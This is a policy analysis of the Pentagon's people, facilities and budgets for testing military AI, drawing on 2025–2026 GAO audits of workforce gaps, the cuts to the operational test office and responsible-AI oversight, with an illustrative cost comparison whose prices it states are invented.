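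The count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO published two other audits between December 2025 and June 2026 that bear on whether the Pentagon has the people and facilities to test what it buys.

### What assurance uses up

Skilled people are probably the scarcest resource. Someone who tests a targeting agent should understand language models, statistics and artillery, and must hold a security clearance. GAO auditors interviewed purchasing officials at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). According to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the officials said they had too few data scientists and software engineers to define requirements, choose performance measures and judge vendors'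 proposals. They also had trouble deciding how to test AI, before and after awarding a contract.

The Pentagon has not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO recommended that it set a timeline for doing so, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it said it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. A year later it had given GAO no further information. The department cut its civilian workforce by about 10%, or more than 78,000 people, in 2025, and GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had not consistently analysed the effects.

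Labelling data also takes staff time. If two people independently label 10,000 images and spend three minutes on each, they need 1,000 hours in total, not counting the time to settle disagreements. When the images are secret, only people with clearances can label them. Secret data also needs secure computers, and the tools testers use on an ordinary network may not be available on a classified one. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the department's responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

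Testers also need ranges, the areas of land, sea and airspace where forces can fly, shoot and jam radios. An AI programme has to compete for range time with missile and aircraft programmes and ordinary training.

### What 3,000 trials might cost

The air force buying a missile-warning system needed about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to show that the miss rate was below 1 in 1,000. All the prices below are invented. Each sortie costs $25,000 for the helicopter, its crew and the range, and each pass over the lamp costs another $500. A simulator that produces realistic infrared scenes costs $2 million to build and check, plus $5 per simulated pass. Passes within a sortie have a correlation of 0.1, as before.

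| Plan | Sorties | Cost | 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, 1 pass per sortie | 3,000 | $76.5 million | 0.10% |
| Live, 5 passes per sortie | 600 | $16.5 million | 0.14% |
| Live, 30 passes per sortie | 100 | $4.0 million | 0.39% |
| Simulation only | 0 | $2.0 million | 0.10%, but only in the simulator |
| Mix of 2,700 simulated and 300 live passes | 60 | $3.7 million | 1.4% from the live passes alone |

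Simulation is the cheapest plan, but it only tests the system against simulated missiles. If the simulated haze is too thin, the system could pass 3,000 trials and still miss real missiles on a hazy day. The live flights have a milder version of the same problem because they use a lamp in place of a missile.

The mix of live and simulated passes looks poor if the testers only count misses, because 300 live passes without a miss prove little about rare failures. The live passes are more useful for checking the simulator. The testers can record how strongly the system responds on each pass and compare those readings with the simulated ones for the same distance and weather. A mismatch would appear in the readings long before it caused a miss. A good match gives the air force some reason to believe the simulated result, though how much is a matter of judgement.

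The difference in cost grows with every update. Testing 12 monthly versions would cost $180,000 in an existing simulator but $198 million if each version were tested on 600 sorties. The air force could save most of that by recording the infrared video from the first flights and playing it to each new version. Replay works for a detector because its output does not affect what the camera sees next. It works much less well for an agent, because a new version might open a different database from the earlier one and receive information that nobody recorded.

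The ranking also depends on the price of the simulator. If it cost $20 million instead of $2 million, a single programme testing one version would do better to fly 600 sorties. Ten programmes sharing it would pay $2 million each, which is the main economic argument for shared test facilities.

### Testing in the budget

The published budget has no line for testing AI. The closest lines are in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists research and testing funds for every part of the department. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

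| Budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, all lines | 349 | 336 | 112 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 305 | 1,674 | 3,834 |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment | 804 | 808 | 1,154 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192 | 440 | 235 |
| Developmental testing | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Central AI office, "Activities" | 9 | 0 | 0 |
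| Central AI office, demonstration and validation | 330 | 14 | 11 |
| Alpha-1, AI development | 49 | 646 | 1,470 |

The second, third and fourth lines belong to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that looks after ranges and test technology. Together they would grow from $1.3 billion in 2025 to $5.2 billion in 2027, while the operational test office would lose two thirds of its budget. The department therefore wants to spend much more on equipment and facilities, which the research and engineering organisation controls, and much less on the office that independently judges the results. Its overall spending on testing would not fall.

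The new equipment may do little for AI. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* describes the largest of these budget lines as a programme to keep test technology up to date with new weapons in general. The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability links laboratories and ranges, so that one test can include a radar in one state and an aircraft in another. It also pays for cyber ranges, which are closed networks where testers can attack a system safely. HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)* lists expansions at two naval sites and an Air Force base. A cyber range would be a good place to test whether an intruder can give orders to an AI agent, but the budget does not show whether anyone plans to do this.

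The central AI office's "Activities" line came closest to funding assurance explicitly. It covered pilots of the responsible AI toolkit and new tools for testing safety and performance, and had $8.9 million in 2025 but nothing since. The work may continue elsewhere, because the department was consolidating its funds for responsible AI, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The Alpha-1 programme may well include some testing, but the budget gives only a single total for it.

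Much of the spending on AI testing is in budget lines that do not mention testing. A programme office usually pays for developmental tests from its own budget, under a contract that also covers writing the software. Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion, or 17%, of the research money requested for 2027. Nobody outside the department can therefore tell whether it spends 1% or 20% of its AI money on testing.

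For 2027 the department requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 486 times what it requested for the operational test office. This is only a rough comparison of priorities, since some of the group's money will presumably pay for tests. Nearly all of that money is also mandatory funding, outside the regular annual appropriations, and Congress may not provide it.

### The cuts at the operational test office

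Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of the operational test office on 27 May 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had filled 106 of its 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut the posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45.

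GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results between January and June 2026. The auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed officials, and read documents from the office and its main contractor, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. They found the office had less capacity to oversee tests. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 over the previous four years.

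The shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. The office had about two programmes for each authorised post before the cuts and almost four in January 2026. The action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they were following more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They had also lost access to test data for about two months because the institute managed the data and its contract had stopped. Some had trouble doing classified work because the office had given up secure rooms.

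Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation eliminated the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That is where one would expect to find AI expertise. Staff also reported a gap in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can leave an AI system with old data, but the cyber unit was back to nine of its ten posts by January.

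The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. Like the software pathway, this route falls outside the automatic oversight that applies to major weapons. Action officers worried that the services could use it to avoid operational tests.

Hegseth's argument for cutting the operational test office is stronger than his critics usually admit. The office mostly reviews tests that the services' own commands carry out, so cutting it does not cancel those tests. Some of its work went beyond what the law required, and GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Programmes also left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests, merging or being cancelled. Hegseth has been open about the trade-off he wants, saying in November 2025 that "we mean to increase acquisition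 risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The projected savings are harder to defend. Even at $250,000 a year each, the 96 lost posts would save only $24 million, so nearly all of the $300 million would have to come from contractors and other test activities. The budgets do not yet show savings on that scale. Shortly after the order, the department requested $318 million for the office in the regular 2026 budget and another $98 million through a separate budget law, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025). Congress provided $336 million, only $13 million less than in 2025. The 2027 request would save $236 million compared with 2025. It would drop the budget line for operational test activities and analyses, and cut live-fire testing from $108 million to $11 million.

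The department has not published the analysis behind the order. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law, but had not received it by May. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter in which members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth for the studies behind the $300 million and urged him to reverse the cuts. They also asked why the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. Those reports were the main way for outsiders to learn which weapons had done badly in tests.

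GAO made no formal recommendations in June and received only technical comments from the department. The operational test office had lost three quarters of its posts and was still analysing its workload. Ideally, it would have done that analysis before the posts were cut.

### Responsible AI in ten cases

The October audit covers the central AI office's responsible AI division, which helps the rest of the department build trustworthy systems. A 2023 memorandum gave the division ten posts, including one for an ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring after its move under the research and engineering chief.

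The division's work was also behind schedule. In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks for putting its responsible AI principles into practice, and 29 remained unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During those months Air Force officials were designing their own oversight and had trouble finding out how other parts of the department handled theirs.

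GAO also surveyed ten military organisations between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI system. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers:

- Seven respondents said that the system's outputs would have continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six said that their offices had identified operational risks, and four said that they had not.
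- Four said that no requirements for the system matched the department's responsible AI tenets.

The three who did not know are a concern because monitoring works only if someone knows who will receive the alarms, though they may have been the wrong people to ask. The seven who answered yes were describing plans, and GAO did not check whether the monitoring would detect a decline.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are, because GAO did not choose the ten systems at random and warned readers not to generalise from them. Even in a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, so practice may have improved or worsened since.

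GAO recommended that the central AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email but did not say when it would issue the charter or fill the empty posts.

### Outdated test policy

The earliest of the three audits, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), covers how the Pentagon tests rather than how many testers it has. Between August 2023 and December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short cycles, collecting user feedback throughout, and using digital twins, which are continually updated virtual copies of a product. GAO also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight weapon programmes.

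The policies for the routes that receive most of the department's weapons money largely lacked these practices. The software pathway's policy included more of them, which is good for AI programmes. GAO also rejected the common complaint that testing causes delay, because programmes often start with unrealistic plans and tests reveal problems that were already there. If testers joined earlier, engineers could fix those problems more cheaply.

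This is a good argument, but the audit does not prove it. GAO compared documents with a list of good practices, and did not measure whether Pentagon programmes that followed the practices delivered sooner. GAO also left out guidance because programmes are free to ignore it, but most of the department's advice on testing AI is guidance. Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul of weapons buying, which came too late for GAO to assess, calls for modern test facilities, which GAO also wants, and for less test oversight.

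The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation, addressed to the Navy, concerned formal agreements to collect feedback from users. According to the August letter from members of Congress, neither the department nor the services had yet carried out any of the 13.

Involving testers earlier takes more of their time, at least at first. An action officer with four programmes instead of two will have less time for early design meetings, so the staff cuts make GAO's December advice harder to follow.

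### No documented failure

None of the three audits identifies a system that failed in service because an office had too few testers. The June audit warns of "undocumented shortfalls", which are hard to count. If an office finds fewer faults after losing most of its staff, the weapons may have improved or the office may have tested them less. Any harm could also take years to appear, since the audit ended 13 months after the order and the department's major programmes are expected to take about 12 years to deliver their first capability.

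Most of the evidence about the effects comes from the remaining action officers, who know the work best but have an interest in getting their colleagues back. GAO could get better evidence by comparing how many serious faults users later found in programmes that left the oversight list and in similar programmes that stayed on it. It would need to exclude programmes that left the list but had finished testing or been cancelled. If there was no difference, Hegseth would have a good case that the oversight was redundant.

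### Ways to pay for better evidence

The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth want him to restore the operational test office's staff and money. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act already requires the secretary to ensure that each year's request is sufficient for the director's duties. Four months after the act became law, the department requested $112 million, a third of the previous year's amount. It can argue that this is sufficient because the section sets no figure.

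A fixed share would be harder to evade. If Congress reserved 1% of each AI programme's budget for independent testing, Alpha-1 would contribute about $15 million in 2027. But the cost of testing a system well depends on how much harm its failure could do, so a cheap targeting system may need more testing than an expensive payroll system. A fixed share would also protect wasteful testing. A minimum testing budget for each targeting system, whatever the system's price, would fit the risk better.

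More independent staff would help only if they were senior enough for others to listen to them. The old deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, were replaced by action officers who also do another job. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the office needs more authority over its staffing and senior posts, and whether the law should require it to oversee middle-tier programmes. Hegseth objects that another layer of review delays weapons that troops need. New posts also help only once qualified people fill them, so a small team of AI specialists who move between the services' test commands may be more realistic than a full set of experts in each.

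Shared tools make those specialists more productive. The central AI office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides software for testing models, including the toolkit that adds haze to images. A programme office can use it instead of paying a contractor to duplicate it. But JATIC has concentrated on models that interpret images, so it would help a team testing the vehicle detector much more than one testing Agent Network. The evaluation harness that the Pentagon wants would cover more kinds of model.

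Sharing also has drawbacks. A fault in a common tool affects every programme that relies on it, and each service would prefer someone else to pay for maintenance. The two months without test data show what can happen when one contractor holds something everyone needs. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider a data repository owned by the department. That would end the dependence on one contract, but a single store of every weapon's weaknesses would attract spies and need strict limits on who can see what.

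The computing sandboxes that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act could also save each programme from building its own secure place to experiment. The central AI office's policy "sandboxes" are meetings in which officials from several agencies compare proposed uses of AI with existing rules. They may reveal a gap in policy, but they don't provide a place to run models.

Vendors could pay for more of the testing. There appears to be no detailed public proposal for this in military AI, but American makers of medical devices already pay for their own trials and pay fees to the regulator. The Pentagon's suggestion to compare bids with different levels of disclosure is a small step toward this, because a vendor that disclosed less would have to charge less to make up for the extra testing.

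One objection is that a company that chooses and pays its tester will get a lenient one. Congress could avoid this by having vendors pay into a common fund from which a government test office hires the testers. Small firms might still struggle to pay, and large ones would add the fee to their prices, so taxpayers would cover much of the cost. They could at least see that cost as a separate item, which they can't in the present budget.
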